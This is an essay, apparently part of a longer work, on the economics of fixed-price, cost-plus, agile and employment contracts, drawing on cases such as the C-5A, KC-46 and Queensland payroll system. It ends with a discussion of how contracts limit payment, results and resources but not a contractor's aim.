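| Complexity | Cost-plus, best design for it | Fixed price, best design for it | Fixed price, design left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.1 | 18.0 | 11.5 |
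| 50 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 |

At a complexity of 25, a buyer who uses cost-plus out of habit gains about 2 if the rule makes her write a proper specification. At 50, the rule also raises the specification from 4 percent complete to 40 percent, but she ends up 2 worse off because the extra drawings and the trouble over changes cost more than the fixed price saves. More precise deliverables would therefore not prove that the order had saved money. The last column shows the worst outcome, in which an officer fixes the price but leaves the specification unchanged.

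The best argument for a fixed-price default is that taxpayers, not contracting officers, pay for the overrun when a contract is loosely written. An officer with thirty contracts to manage saves a week by writing a loose one. Requiring a justification makes the loose contract more work. This should help if many cost-reimbursement contracts cover work that someone could have described, as some consulting contracts surely do. A survey of 2,000 farms with a set list of questions is easy to specify, but advice on merging two agencies' payroll systems is hard to specify, at least until someone has examined both.

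Critics reply that the check works in only one direction. Under the revised rules, an officer who chooses a firm fixed price for anything other than research or a major system doesn't have to document the reason, so nobody asks whether the specification was good enough. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Fixed Price, First Choice* (2026) points out that a fixed price does not remove uncertainty when requirements are still changing or depend on later government decisions. It predicts that the order will most affect complex services, construction-related work and jobs close to development. Koses's agency and the others now also have to defend choosing a cost-plus contract, and Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Encourages Fixed-Price Federal Contracting* (2026) suggests that rivals could use a poor justification as grounds for a protest.

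Staffing probably determines which column of the table applies. The order provides for training in fixed-price contracting, and *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026), an official notice, announces a set of courses, but neither adds contracting officers. In Warren and Huff's defence data, busier offices used more firm fixed prices and still had more contracts terminated. A mandate without extra staff might have roughly the same effect.

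Private buyers use both fixed-price and cost-plus contracts, as the industry accounts of building in Northern California suggest, although Trump also presented fixed prices as the best practice of private business.

### Earlier attempts

The US government has required fixed prices before, as the title of Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself, But It Often Rhymes* (2026) suggests. In the mid-1960s, the Air Force adopted total package procurement, in which contractors competed for a single contract to develop and produce a weapon, with prices set at the start. Lockheed won the C-5A transport aircraft on these terms in 1965, before anyone had built one. Its costs rose so far that in 1971 the government rewrote the contract to reimburse them, and Lockheed accepted a fixed loss of $200 million. By then the Pentagon had abandoned total package procurement, which involved buying a whole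 system at once, the practice Williamson was criticising at the time.

The Navy tried a fixed price again with the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft. In 1988, it gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price incentive contract to develop the aircraft, with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The aircraft grew heavier and fell behind schedule, and the companies asked for relief from the price. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, before any A-12 had flown. The two sides fought in court over who was to blame until they settled in 2014. The ceiling limited what the Navy would pay for a finished aircraft, but the Navy never received one.

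In March 2009, President Barack Obama warned agencies about relying too heavily on cost-reimbursement (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In his memorandum, he preferred fixed prices and reserved cost-reimbursement for when an agency could not define its requirements well enough. His reasoning was closer to the economists' than Trump's is.

The C-5A and the A-12 had prices set before development. Trump's order exempts development from its main requirements, so it does not directly repeat that mistake. But it does cover early production, which can be hard to distinguish from development.

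### The KC-46 tanker

The KC-46, which refuels other aircraft in flight, looked like a good candidate for a fixed price because Boeing based it on the 767, an airliner it had been building for decades. In 2011, the Air Force and Boeing signed a fixed-price incentive contract for development with a target price of about $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.9 billion. They also set prices for the first production lots, and ceilings for later ones, years before the design was finished.

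Boeing paid all development costs above the ceiling. By the end of 2024, it had recorded losses of more than $7 billion on development and production together, well over the ceiling itself. The Air Force did not have to cover those losses, but its aircraft arrived late. It had expected 18 tankers by August 2017 and received the first in January 2019.

Two defects in the KC-46 tanker show where the fixed price stopped protecting the buyer. The operator guides the refuelling boom by watching a screen, and the cameras gave a poor picture in some light. Boeing agreed in 2020 to replace the system at its own expense. The boom was also too stiff for the A-10, a slow attack aircraft that couldn't push hard enough against it to stay connected. The specification didn't cover this problem, even though the KC-46 was derived from a familiar airliner. Boeing had built the boom to the agreed standard,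 so the Air Force paid for the redesign.

Judged by price alone, the contract was a success for taxpayers. The argument against it is that companies may refuse to bid on the next one. In the thesis *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Besser (2025), an Air Force contracting officer, reports that Boeing's chief financial officer said the company did not intend to sign new fixed-price development contracts, and that the head of L3Harris said the industry was increasingly unwilling to bid for them. Mergers have left the Pentagon with five main contractors, so each refusal can raise the price. Suppose three companies could build an aircraft for 100, 104 and 115, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. If the second company doesn't bid, the price rises from 104 to 115, although the winner's costs have not changed.

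Executives have an interest in complaining about risk, and they may bid again when they need the work, but their companies' losses are real. Besser notes that Northrop Grumman has reported losing more than a billion dollars on a fixed-price contract for early production, a stage the order doesn't exempt. He concludes that cost-plus should remain the main contract for major weapons, especially early in development, with incentives for contractors to estimate costs honestly.

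### Early production

Frank Kendall, then acting head of Pentagon acquisition, doubted that the contract type made much difference in low-rate production, the small first batches that come before full output. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fix Isn't In*, he said the data he had seen showed no significant difference in results between cost-plus and fixed-price contracts, and that "maybe that's not where we should be trying to put our effort."

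Kendall suggested that contractors already had reason to perform well because they wanted the much larger orders for full production and feared cancellation. His explanation resembles the condition for a self-enforcing agreement, with full production as the future business at stake.

He gave no figures, and officials do not assign contract types at random. Equal results would mean that whichever type was given the riskier programmes had done rather well. GAO's later finding that contract type made no difference to 21 weapon programmes has the same weakness. Still, both results count against expecting large savings from requiring fixed prices in early production. They are less relevant to consulting, where a contractor may have no large follow-on order to protect.

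### How the order could be tested

Researchers could get around the problem of assignment by comparing contracts just above and just below each agency's approval threshold, before and after the new rules took effect in July 2026. The thresholds differ by agency, so a $20 million cost-plus contract needs the agency head's approval at the Department of Agriculture but not at NASA.

If Trump is right, contracts above the threshold should move to fixed prices, and their specifications should become more precise without a rise in bids or change orders. If the work was hard to describe, the move should bring higher bids, fewer bidders and more changes after signing. Redstone GCI, which sells help with both pricing and change orders, already advises contractors to price in the extra risk and prepare for a possible surge in change orders. Federal records contain the prices and the changes, but someone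 would have to read the specifications to judge whether they had become more precise.

Officers could spoil the comparison by splitting a $12 million job into two of $6 million. A cluster of contracts just under $10 million would be evidence of this.

Existing contracts that agencies convert to fixed prices would provide a second test, because the form of payment changes while the work stays the same. If an agency can then describe in detail what it had left vague for years, that would suggest the work itself did not prevent a detailed description. But the two sides will also have spent those years learning what the job involves, as the Air Force and its engine makers did before they agreed on firmer prices. A fair comparison would therefore need similar contracts that stayed on cost-plus and had run for just as long.

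## Why software buyers moved away from fixed-price contracts

While the US government pushes its agencies towards fixed prices, many buyers of custom software have moved the other way over the past twenty-five years. Under their older method, copied from construction, analysts spent months writing down everything the program had to do, suppliers bid a fixed price on that document, and the winner designed, programmed and tested the system in that order. Programmers call this sequence the waterfall because the work flows only one way. Users often first saw the program in the final tests, when changing it was expensive.

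### Why full specifications fail

People often find out what they want from a program by using it. Suppose a hospital orders a screen that shows the free beds on each ward. Once it is on the wall, the nurses realise they need to know which beds will be free by the evening. They could not have told the supplier earlier, because nobody had thought of it. *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance* (Gopal and Koka, 2009), a study of outsourced software projects, accepts that buyers sometimes cannot state their requirements exactly.

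The other difficulty is detail. To implement "staff can book leave online", a programmer has to know what happens when someone books half a day, when a public holiday falls during the leave, or when a night shift runs into it. Each answer adds a sentence to the specification and a condition to the program. A specification that settled every such question would be nearly as long as the program and almost as much work to write, whereas drawing a wall takes far less work than building it.

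In the Bajari–Tadelis model, the cost of a complete software design approaches the cost of the whole job, because most of the work is settling the details. Suppose a program costs 100, with 70 spent on working out details and 30 on coding and testing them. A fixed price that made the supplier 15 percent more efficient would save 15 if it covered the whole program. But a buyer who pays for a complete specification first has already spent 70, so the fixed price can save only 4.5 on the remaining 30.

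Some programs are much easier to describe than to write. A buyer who wants to convert files from one published format to another can point to the two formats and test the result. Replacing an old program with a new one that does the same thing is harder to describe, because even though the old program can serve as the reference, somebody still has to find out what it does.

### A payroll system in Queensland

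In December 2007, the Australian state of Queensland hired IBM to replace the failing payroll system of its public hospital service, Queensland Health. IBM had offered a stopgap, a like-for-like replacement with minimal functions. The price was A$6.19 million, which IEEE Spectrum's *Outstanding success or nightmare* describes as fixed.

Chesterman (2013), a retired judge, led the official inquiry into what went wrong and reported its findings in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*. The state and IBM gave themselves about a month to define the work, and the contract did not say where "minimal" functions ended. Chesterman thought that perhaps the best way to find out what the system had to do was to sit with the payroll clerks as they worked. IBM's staff did not do this, apparently because it would have taken too long. The state then accepted a description of the work that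 was incomplete and full of qualifications.

Within about six months, the two sides were arguing over how the payroll would connect to the hospitals' finance system, and the state paid IBM A$1.88 million for the delay. They made about 220 changes to the contract, many to add requirements that someone had "missed". A mid-2009 attempt to settle the scope permanently cost A$9 million and failed. Testers found thousands of defects, and managers downgraded the severity of some and postponed repairs. By the time the system went live in March 2010, about 18 months late, IBM's price had reached A$25.7 million. Many hospital staff then received the wrong pay or none.

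Newman (2013), then Queensland's premier, gave parliament a much larger and better-known figure of about A$1.2 billion for the system's projected cost by 2017. That figure includes running costs, so it is not an overrun on the contract. Processing each fortnight's pay took more than 800 employees, and Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* reports a KPMG estimate of A$416.6 million for three years of running costs. Some of that money would have gone on payroll staff under any system.

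IBM accepted some responsibility, but Technology Decisions' *Queensland Government bans IBM from future contracts* reports its claim that success was nearly impossible because the state had not stated its requirements or committed to a fixed scope. At the inquiry, IBM argued that a software developer can know what correct pay is only from the customer's rules. Chesterman replied that the state had hired IBM to design the system as well as build it, partly for its experience with such projects, so IBM could not simply wait for instructions.

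The case is weaker evidence against fixed prices than it seems. The attempt at a full specification was poor, resting on a month of hurried questions, and Chesterman blamed haste, muddled management and a passive customer more than the form of payment. With short stages, a clerk could have seen a trial payslip early in 2008. But the state's managers overrode clear warnings from their own tester before the launch, and more tests would have helped little if they had ignored those too.

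### How agile contracting works

Agile development means building a program in short cycles and revising the plan after each one. 18F's guide *Buying custom software development services* explains how to write a contract for agile development. 18F was a software team in the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other US federal agencies. The guide was an official publication in 2024, and current and former federal employees now host a copy on an unofficial website.

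18F has a practical reason for avoiding one large specification. An agency may wait two years for its budget, sign a contract in the third year and receive the software after five or more, by which time its needs have changed. The method it recommends runs roughly as follows:

1. A small team builds a prototype of one part of the system, which often exposes problems that nobody could have found on paper.
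2. The agency writes a short statement of objectives. It describes the purpose of the product, a first list of wanted features (the backlog) and limits such as security rules.
3. The agency chooses a supplier mainly on its technical approach, its staff and code it has written before. Price carries less weight, and 18F recommends limiting proposals to five pages.
4. The two sides sign a time-and-materials contract with a ceiling price, for three years at most.
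5. An agency employee called the product owner ranks the backlog, and the team builds the features at the top in a cycle called a sprint, often two weeks long.
6. At the end of each sprint, the agency checks that the new code is complete, tested, accessible, deployed, documented and secure. The agency owns the place where the team stores the code.
7. Users try the result, the product owner ranks the list again, and the next sprint begins. If the agency wants to stop, it assigns no more work and keeps what it has.

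The agency can estimate the cost from the team's size. In 18F's example, a team of nine at average rates from June 2024 costs $1.96 million a year, or about $76,000 per two-week sprint. An agency that stops after six sprints has spent about $450,000 and owns the work finished so far.

| | Fixed-price build | Agile contract |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Set at signing | Chosen sprint by sprint |
| Cost | Set for those features | Set by the size of the team and the time, up to a ceiling |
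| End date | Delivery of the whole system | End of the period, or sooner if the buyer stops |
| Quality checks | Mostly at the end | Every sprint |
| If the work is harder than expected | The supplier loses money or seeks a change order | The lowest-ranked features go unbuilt |

Suppose a budget is meant to cover 40 features, but each takes 50% longer than expected. The team finishes 26, and the buyer goes without the 14 she wanted least. Harde, who writes on software requirements, therefore argues that a project without a full specification need not run out of control. His argument is persuasive for a website, which is useful with 26 features. But a payroll system that can't handle overtime is not much use, so a buyer who needs all 40 features has to raise the budget.

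Paying by the hour also brings back moral hazard. 18F claims that time-and-materials contracts protect the government better than other types because suppliers bill only for hours worked, and a false invoice can cost them three times the damage. That penalty deters suppliers from inventing hours but not from working slowly. The product owner provides stronger protection, since they can judge every two weeks whether the team has produced $76,000 worth of software. The role is close to a full-time job, and GSA warns agencies in its slides that a part-time leader sets a project up for failure.

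Agencies can still use this method under the recent US order on fixed prices. 18F recommends budgets below $10 million, and at most agencies a contract of that size does not need the agency head's approval.

### What the studies found

*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2003) examined 93 projects by a leading Indian supplier. According to a later correction by Gopal and colleagues, 55 of the contracts were fixed-price and 38 were time and materials. Uncertain requirements, team size and staff shortages all helped explain which type the two sides chose.

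However, in Gopal and Koka's sample of 105 projects from an Indian supplier, requirements were about as unstable under fixed-price contracts as under time-and-materials contracts. Many clients had evidently agreed to a fixed price before they had finished deciding what they wanted. Unstable requirements lowered both the supplier's profit and the quality of the software.

In the same study, however, the supplier's managers rated quality higher on the fixed-price projects. *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), which covers 100 projects, suggests why. Suppliers put their better-trained people on fixed-price work, where they carry the risk, and better quality raised their profit margins only on that work. A client who pays by the hour may therefore get a weaker team unless it interviews the people who will do the work, as 18F recommends.

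Gopal and Koka also measured how flexibly the two sides handled payments, warranties, testing and disputes. Flexibility raised the supplier's profit under fixed-price contracts and software quality under time-and-materials contracts, but had little effect on quality in the first case or profit in the second. A client paying by the hour therefore has more to gain in quality from a good relationship than one paying a fixed price.

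These results come from a single supplier whose own managers rated the quality, although their ratings matched the defect counts available for 46 projects. Paying by the hour also doesn't mean working in an agile way, since a supplier can bill for its time while following the waterfall. *Agile Software Development Practices and Success in Outsourced Projects* studies agile practices more directly, through a survey of sponsors and developers on 60 projects. Making decisions jointly with the client improved results, as did continuous integration (frequently combining and testing everyone's code). But analysing requirements throughout the project made results worse. Agile contracting depends on that practice, so the finding should worry its supporters, although 60 projects are too few to settle the matter.

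The type of contract can affect a software project directly or indirectly, a distinction Jørgensen, Mohagheghi and Grimstad (2017) draw in the title of *Direct and indirect connections between type of contract and software project outcome*. Hourly payment might help directly, by removing arguments over changes. Or it might help indirectly, if clients who pay by the hour watch the work more closely, in which case a client who changed only the payment would gain little.

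*Software development contracts* (Jørgensen, 2017) considers the supplier's risk of financial loss, which could raise or lower quality. A supplier that still expects a profit from a fixed price has reason to assign good staff, as the Indian firm did. But if it has bid 100 for work that will cost 130, it has reason to move them to another job. Competitive bidding makes such losses more likely because the supplier that most underestimates the work tends to win.

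Industry surveys, which give more dramatic figures, are a poor guide to the choice of contract. An earlier guide by 18F quotes a success rate from the Standish Group, a consultancy that counts a large project as a success if it finished satisfactorily, on time and within budget. A project that ran a month late because users asked for a better screen would fail that test. An agile team can nearly always meet the deadline and the budget by dropping features, so it would look more successful even if it delivered less.

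### When a fixed price is still better

A buyer sometimes needs to know what a particular result will cost before she commits any money. Training slides in DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing* (2013), written for US defence officials, call predictable cost the biggest advantage of a fixed price, but say this depends on how certain the scope is. A spending ceiling on an agile contract also makes spending predictable, but the buyer still can't predict what she will get for the money.

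Small, familiar jobs suit a fixed price. A hairdresser who wants a booking page can hire a firm that has built fifty of them for, say, $8,000. If she paid by the hour instead and spent two days a week for two months supervising the work, her time alone would cost $6,400 at $400 a day.

Large buyers may also lack the skill to supervise. *A Knowledge-Based Perspective on Contract Choice in Application Outsourcing* treats the choice of contract as a choice of who mainly coordinates the work, the supplier under a fixed price or the client under time and materials. A client with no programmers on staff might do better to leave coordination to the supplier, even if changes then cost more. But it would also struggle to write the specification, so it may need to hire someone independent to do that.

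### How far the shift went

Buyers adopted agile methods more readily than they gave up fixed prices. Zijdemans points out in a Leiden University thesis that agile projects had to use contract types older than agile development, and that a fixed price or scope limits how agile a project can be. *Outsourcing Agile Projects with Time-and-Material Contracts*, a study of a Danish government agency that successfully moved away from fixed-price contracts, reports that the dominance of fixed prices had made clients reluctant to try agile methods with outside suppliers.

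Many contracts fell between fixed-price and time-and-materials. Fink, Lichtenstein and Wyss (2013), in *Ex post adaptations and hybrid contracts in software development services*, studied 270 contracts of an international bank and argued that volatile specifications lead to several variations on both types. Some time-and-materials contracts capped the price, and some fixed-price contracts limited how far the specification could change.

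Company accounts also show that fixed-price contracts remained in wide use. According to Mint's *Clocking out*, published in 2026, they brought in 43 percent of revenue at the IT services company Cognizant in 2022 and 47 percent in 2025. At Infosys, the share rose from 53 to 54 percent in the three years to March 2025. These figures include maintenance and other services as well as new software.

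Mint attributes the recent rise in fixed-price work to AI tools that let fewer people do the same work. If a supplier charges $50 an hour for a 1,000-hour job and each hour costs it $35, it earns $15,000. If an AI tool cuts the job to 600 hours, its profit falls to $9,000 under hourly billing but rises to $29,000 under a fixed price of $50,000, leaving aside the cost of the tool. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to prefer fixed prices, even if no one has become better at describing software. At Tech Mahindra, another Indian firm, the gap in operating margins is already close to 8 percent in favour of fixed-price work. Gopal and Koka had found time and materials more profitable for the supplier they studied.

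Clients want the saving too. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026) reports that they are demanding steep price cuts, and Dhruvaraj's *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (2026) reports that some are doing so before their contracts expire. In the example, a client that forced the fixed price down to $35,000 would leave the supplier with $14,000, roughly what it earned before it used the tool.

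Suppliers are also promoting outcome-based prices, which depend on a measured result. Das's *As AI changes pricing, IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals* describes a Tech Mahindra deal tied to a 40 percent fall in support requests. Das also reports that almost all revenue in the industry still comes from the two traditional forms, and that Infosys has seen no large change. Outcome prices are most common in routine office services, where a result such as a correctly processed invoice is easier to measure than the quality of a program. They cover about 80 percent of Tata Consultancy Services' contracts for finance, human resources and similar work, according to Financial Express' *A smaller team augmented by AI tooling can now credibly bid*.

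The move back to fixed prices is real but small, and most of the evidence for it comes from executives and analysts who have an interest in promoting it. As recently as July 2025, Mint's *World's top companies are realizing AI benefits* reported that AI was moving clients away from traditional fixed-price contracts.

AI tools could still make fixed prices more workable even if specifications don't improve. If a feature that a client rejects takes 40 hours to rebuild instead of 100, a supplier can absorb more changes before asking for more money. In terms of the Bajari–Tadelis model, a gap in the design then costs less under a fixed price. Change orders would become rarer even though descriptions of the work stayed just as vague, so a rising share of fixed-price contracts would not show that software had become easier to specify.

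## Employment as a contract for unspecified work

Under an agile contract, the product owner decides every two weeks what the supplier's programmers will do next, while an employer can redirect employees every morning. Employment is at the opposite end of the range from a fixed-price contract, because the buyer purchases the right to direct someone's work within limits, without specifying a result. The economist Herbert Simon observed that most people in a modern economy are employees and asked why they are not all independent contractors (Simon 1991).

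### Coase on why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) similarly asked why anyone needs managers if prices coordinate production as well as some economists believed. Inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it, not because the other department pays more.

Coase's answer was that using the market costs money. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, whereas an employer signs one contract with each worker. Suppose a property company needs 200 small repairs a year, and agreeing terms with a tradesman costs $40 each time, or $8,000 a year. If hiring and supervising a handyman costs $6,000 a year on top of his wages, the company should hire him. With only 100 repairs, it should keep calling tradesmen. Coase expected managers to make more mistakes as a firm took on more work, so he thought the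 firm would stop growing when organising one more transaction itself cost as much as using the market for it.

Coase also argued that the longer a contract lasts, the harder it is for the buyer to say what she will want done. The supplier may not mind which of several jobs it does, but the buyer will, and she doesn't yet know which one she will need. The two sides therefore agree only on the limits of what she can ask for, and she fills in the details later. He thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, because a buyer of goods can usually name the main items in advance.

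Coase checked his definition against real firms using the English law of master and servant. A master could tell a servant when to work, what to do and how to do it, but an independent contractor managed its own work and owed only the result. The form of payment did not distinguish them, since a business can sell its services for a fixed sum and an employee can be paid mainly through a share of the profits. Coase admitted that there is no sharp line between the two, because they differ only in how much direction is given.

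### Simon's model

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, worked out when a buyer should prefer an employment contract to what he called a sales contract. In a sales contract, the two sides agree on the task and the price. In an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage for any task in an agreed set, and the employer picks one later, after learning which is most useful.

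Suppose the property company wants a handyman for one week next month, either to clear gutters or to paint fences. The week is equally likely to be wet or dry. The table shows what each task would be worth to the company.

| Task | Wet week | Dry week | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing gutters | 1,000 | 300 | 650 |
| Painting fences | 400 | 800 | 600 |

Either task costs the handyman 500, including his effort and what he could earn elsewhere, and competition keeps his wage at that level. If the company has to choose the task when it hires him, it chooses the gutters and gains 150 on average. If it hires him for either task, it can choose gutters in a wet week and fences in a dry one, so the work is worth 900 on average and the company gains 400.

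In general, employment is better than naming the task in advance if

**E[max(v₁, v₂)] − max(E[v₁], E[v₂]) > extra cost to the worker**

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two tasks to the employer and E means the average over what may happen. The left side is the benefit of choosing late, here 900 − 650 = 250. The right side is the rise in the wage that the worker needs because he may have to do either task. It is zero in the example, but if painting cost the handyman 700, he would want 600 on average and the company would still come out 150 ahead. At 1,000 the advantage would disappear. If one task were the better choice in any weather, the left side would be zero and the company might as well name it.

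Simon also asked how much authority a worker should rationally accept. Suppose the company could order the handyman to work on a steep roof. In a wet week this work is worth 1,050 to the company, but the danger makes it cost him 1,500. Once they have agreed on the wage, the company prefers the roof to the gutters because the roof is worth 50 more to it and he bears the risk. Knowing this, he would demand 1,000 in advance, the average of 1,500 and 500. The work would be worth only 925 on average, so the company would lose 75 instead of gaining 400. Both sides therefore have reason to exclude roofs from the contract.

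Williamson pointed out in a 1975 book that the comparison leaves out another option. The company could wait until the week begins and then hire someone for whichever task it needs, which would also gain 400. Raith (2023) refines and generalises Simon's theory, and treats such a series of short contracts as the closest alternative to employment. Employment is better only if bargaining every week is expensive. It may be, particularly if the handyman knows where the stopcocks are and a newcomer would waste a day finding them, because the handyman can then raise his price by the value of that day.

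### Adapting by instruction

Williamson's main argument for firms was that they adapt more easily when one change affects several people. If a builder has to move a pipe, the electrician, the carpenter and the plasterer may all have to change their plans. If they are subcontractors, the builder may need three change orders, and any of the three can hold out for more money. If they are employees, the foreman can tell them what to do. Williamson added that courts will hear a dispute between two companies over a change but generally leave two departments of one company to settle theirs internally, so a manager can make the final decision.

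Employees have less reason than contractors to save money, so Williamson expected firms to do work in-house mainly when it needs frequent, coordinated changes. Bajari and Tadelis later reached a similar conclusion about complex products.

The economist Scott Masten tested this prediction in 1984 on nearly 1,900 components of a large aerospace system. He estimated how likely the contractor was to make a part itself, depending on how complex the part was and whether its design was useful only to that contractor.

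| | Standard design | Specialised design |
|---|---|---|
| Simple part | Under 1% | 31% |
| Complex part | 2% | 92% |

Complexity had little effect on whether the contractor made or bought standard parts, which many suppliers could make. It had a large effect for specialised parts, as Tadelis and Williamson's later model would predict. The data come from a single contractor, though. A company that makes a part in-house also still works from detailed drawings, so Masten's results are better evidence about who makes complex parts than about whether anyone can specify them.

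### Which services cities contract out

*Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) studies the choice between employment and contracting more directly. In the model, a city can set either the time a worker must spend or the standard the work must meet, and should never pay to set both. A contractor held to a standard will find the cheapest mix of time and effort, so a rule about hours could only raise the cost.

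Suppose a city wants ten flowerbeds weeded, and a gardener could earn $30 an hour elsewhere. An employee who makes no special effort weeds one bed an hour, so the job costs $300. A contractor paid a fixed price works twice as fast but wants the equivalent of $40 an hour because the work is harder, so the job costs $200. The city should use the contractor if writing a standard for the weeding and checking the work against it would cost less than $100. Levin and Tadelis assume that each further improvement in quality is harder to specify than the last, so a city that cares a lot about quality is more likely to use its own staff.

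Levin and Tadelis combined surveys from 1997 and 2002 covering 1,043 US cities and 41,227 city-service pairs. City employees alone provided 60 percent of the services, private contractors provided at least part of 20 percent, and other public agencies 12 percent. Levin and Tadelis then asked 23 city managers to rate 30 services on how hard it is to measure quality, how unpredictable the requirements are and how hard it is to replace a contractor. The managers rated policing the hardest to contract for, and reading utility meters and towing vehicles the easiest. Nearly 90 percent of cities used their own employees for policing, while more than 80 percent used private firms for towing.

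A service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for was about 8 percentage points less likely to go to a private firm, a fall of roughly 40 percent. A similar increase in how much residents cared about quality lowered the chance by 4 or 5 points. The increase in contracting difficulty lowered it by 13.7 points in cities with more than 50,000 people and by 7.6 points in the smallest cities. The smallest cities mostly turned to another public agency instead, perhaps because they were too small to run the service efficiently themselves.

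The ratings cannot show which difficulty matters, because 23 of the 30 services scored high on all three or low on all three. A city may keep policing in-house because it can't describe the work, can't measure it or couldn't replace the contractor. The study also compares cities at only one point in time, and only 20 to 25 percent of the cities that received each survey replied.

Some differences in contracting out came from the buyer, as they did in federal contracting offices. A city that already contracted out one more service than a similar city was 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to contract out any given service, and Levin and Tadelis used the mix of services each city had to provide to check that experience was the cause. Cities with public-employee bargaining units contracted out less, although unionisation does not make a service harder to describe in a contract. Andersson,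 Jordahl and Josephson (2019), in *Outsourcing Public Services*, report that economists have struggled to find general causes of outsourcing, and list patronage and ideology alongside transaction costs as possible causes.

### Objections to the theory

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied in a 1972 article that employers have any special authority. They compared an employer who tells a secretary to type a letter instead of filing a document with a shopper who tells a grocer to sell her tuna instead of bread. In their view, the employer, like the shopper, can do little more than stop dealing with the other party. They explained firms by teamwork instead. When two men lift a crate onto a truck, nobody can tell how much each contributed, so someone has to watch them. The watcher will be most careful if he is the residual claimant, who keeps what is left after everyone else is paid. This explanation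 fits a loading crew, but it fits less well when an employee, such as the secretary, works alone.

The comparison with the grocer leaves out the feature that Simon's model depends on, which is that an employer can change the task without agreeing a new price. A shopper pays for each item, but a secretary earns the same salary whether she types or files. Hart and Moore later pointed out that a grocer who loses a customer keeps the shop, while a secretary who loses her job also loses the use of the office, its files and its machines. That gives her employer more power over her than a shopper has over a grocer, though an employer has less power over a programmer who can easily take her skills to another company.

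Simon's handyman also does whatever he agreed to do, which real employees may not. If he works so slowly that both tasks lose more than about 28 percent of their value, the company would do better to specify the gutters in advance and hold a contractor to the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, call it a puzzle that employment contracts so often specify fixed wages. They explain this by arguing that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the rest. Sears had this problem when it paid mechanics according to the repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics talked customers into unnecessary work, and Gibbons reports that Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. Some employers reward qualities they can't measure. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on the supervisor's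 judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

Buyers can leave work unspecified without hiring employees. Cities often hire outside lawyers, even though managers rated legal work hard to contract for, and usually pay them for their time rather than for a result. Repeat dealing also makes informal agreements possible, and these let suppliers adapt to changes. But employers can specify a task closely, for instance by giving a meter reader a list of addresses. Whether a worker is on the payroll is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone could have specified the work.

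### An open task within a limited role

Employment contracts leave the task open but not the role. Coase noted that a worker who accepted no limits at all would be agreeing to voluntary slavery, which a court would not enforce. Suppose a hospital hires a supplies clerk on these terms:

| Limit on | The clerk's terms |
|---|---|
| Hours | 37 a week |
| Budget | Orders of up to $5,000 without a manager's signature |
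| Powers | May order from approved suppliers; may not hire staff or open patient records |
| Conduct | No gifts from suppliers |

None of these terms describes what the clerk will buy tomorrow. They are much shorter than a list of everything the hospital might need, and they still apply when the hospital opens a new ward. A fixed-price contract usually specifies the result instead and leaves most of the means to the contractor. A roofer must deliver the roof in the drawings but chooses the crew, the hours and most of the methods, subject to safety law and the terms for using the site. An employer who tells a worker to clear a blocked drain by Friday, whatever it takes, has also specified the result and left the means almost open.

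Limits on a role restrict the resources or powers a worker can use, but they may be looser than they appear. The clerk could place twenty orders of $4,900 in a day and spend $98,000 without breaking a rule, so the hospital also needs a monthly budget. Her hours limit how much she works each week, but the job continues until she or the hospital ends it.

Much of the role is also unwritten. If a manager tells the clerk to get masks by Friday at any cost, she knows he does not mean stealing them from the clinic next door. The hospital can leave such limits out because the law, her training and ordinary decency supply them. Anyone who gives open-ended instructions to an AI system has to ask what will supply those limits for the system.

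## Whether a bounded contract means a bounded goal

The hospital clerk's contract limits her hours, her budget and her powers, but not what she is trying to achieve. Delegated work can have four kinds of limit:

- on the buyer's payment: the most she will have to pay
- on the result: what counts as finished work
- on the resources: the time, money and powers the contractor may use
- on the aim: what the contractor is trying to achieve, and how far it will go to achieve it

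A buyer who sets one of these has not necessarily set the others.

| Contract | Payment | Result | Resources | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | Limited | Limited | Open | Open |
| Cost-plus with a fixed fee | Limited by a cost ceiling | Loosely limited | Limited by the same ceiling | Open |
| Time and materials with a ceiling | Limited | Open | Limited in hours | Open |
| Salaried job | Limited per month | Open | Limited in hours, budget and powers | Open |

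None of these contracts limits the contractor's goal, because a contract can only change what the contractor gains from each action. A firm that wants to maximize profit still wants to after signing. A fixed price may show that the buyer could describe the result, but it does not show that whoever does the work will stop at a sensible point.

### One firm, two contracts

Suppose a firm can build a footbridge for 100 in the ordinary way. It can also look for savings, but each one takes more effort to find than the last, and a total saving of x takes effort the firm values at x²/20. Under a fixed price of 110, the firm keeps everything it saves, so it looks until saving one more unit would take a full unit's worth of effort. That happens at a saving of 10, so the bridge costs 90. Under cost-plus with a fixed fee of 8, any saving goes to the town, so the firm doesn't look.

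The owners of the firm want the same thing in both cases. The firm stops looking for savings at 10 because the cost of effort rises, not because the price is fixed. If effort became five times cheaper, perhaps because software did the looking, the firm would go on until it had saved 50. Few bridges can be built for half the cost without changing the bridge, so many of the later savings would come from thinner paint and cheaper bearings, wherever the specification allowed them. An incentive contract, which lets the contractor keep only part of a saving, would end the search sooner, but still because of the rising cost of effort.

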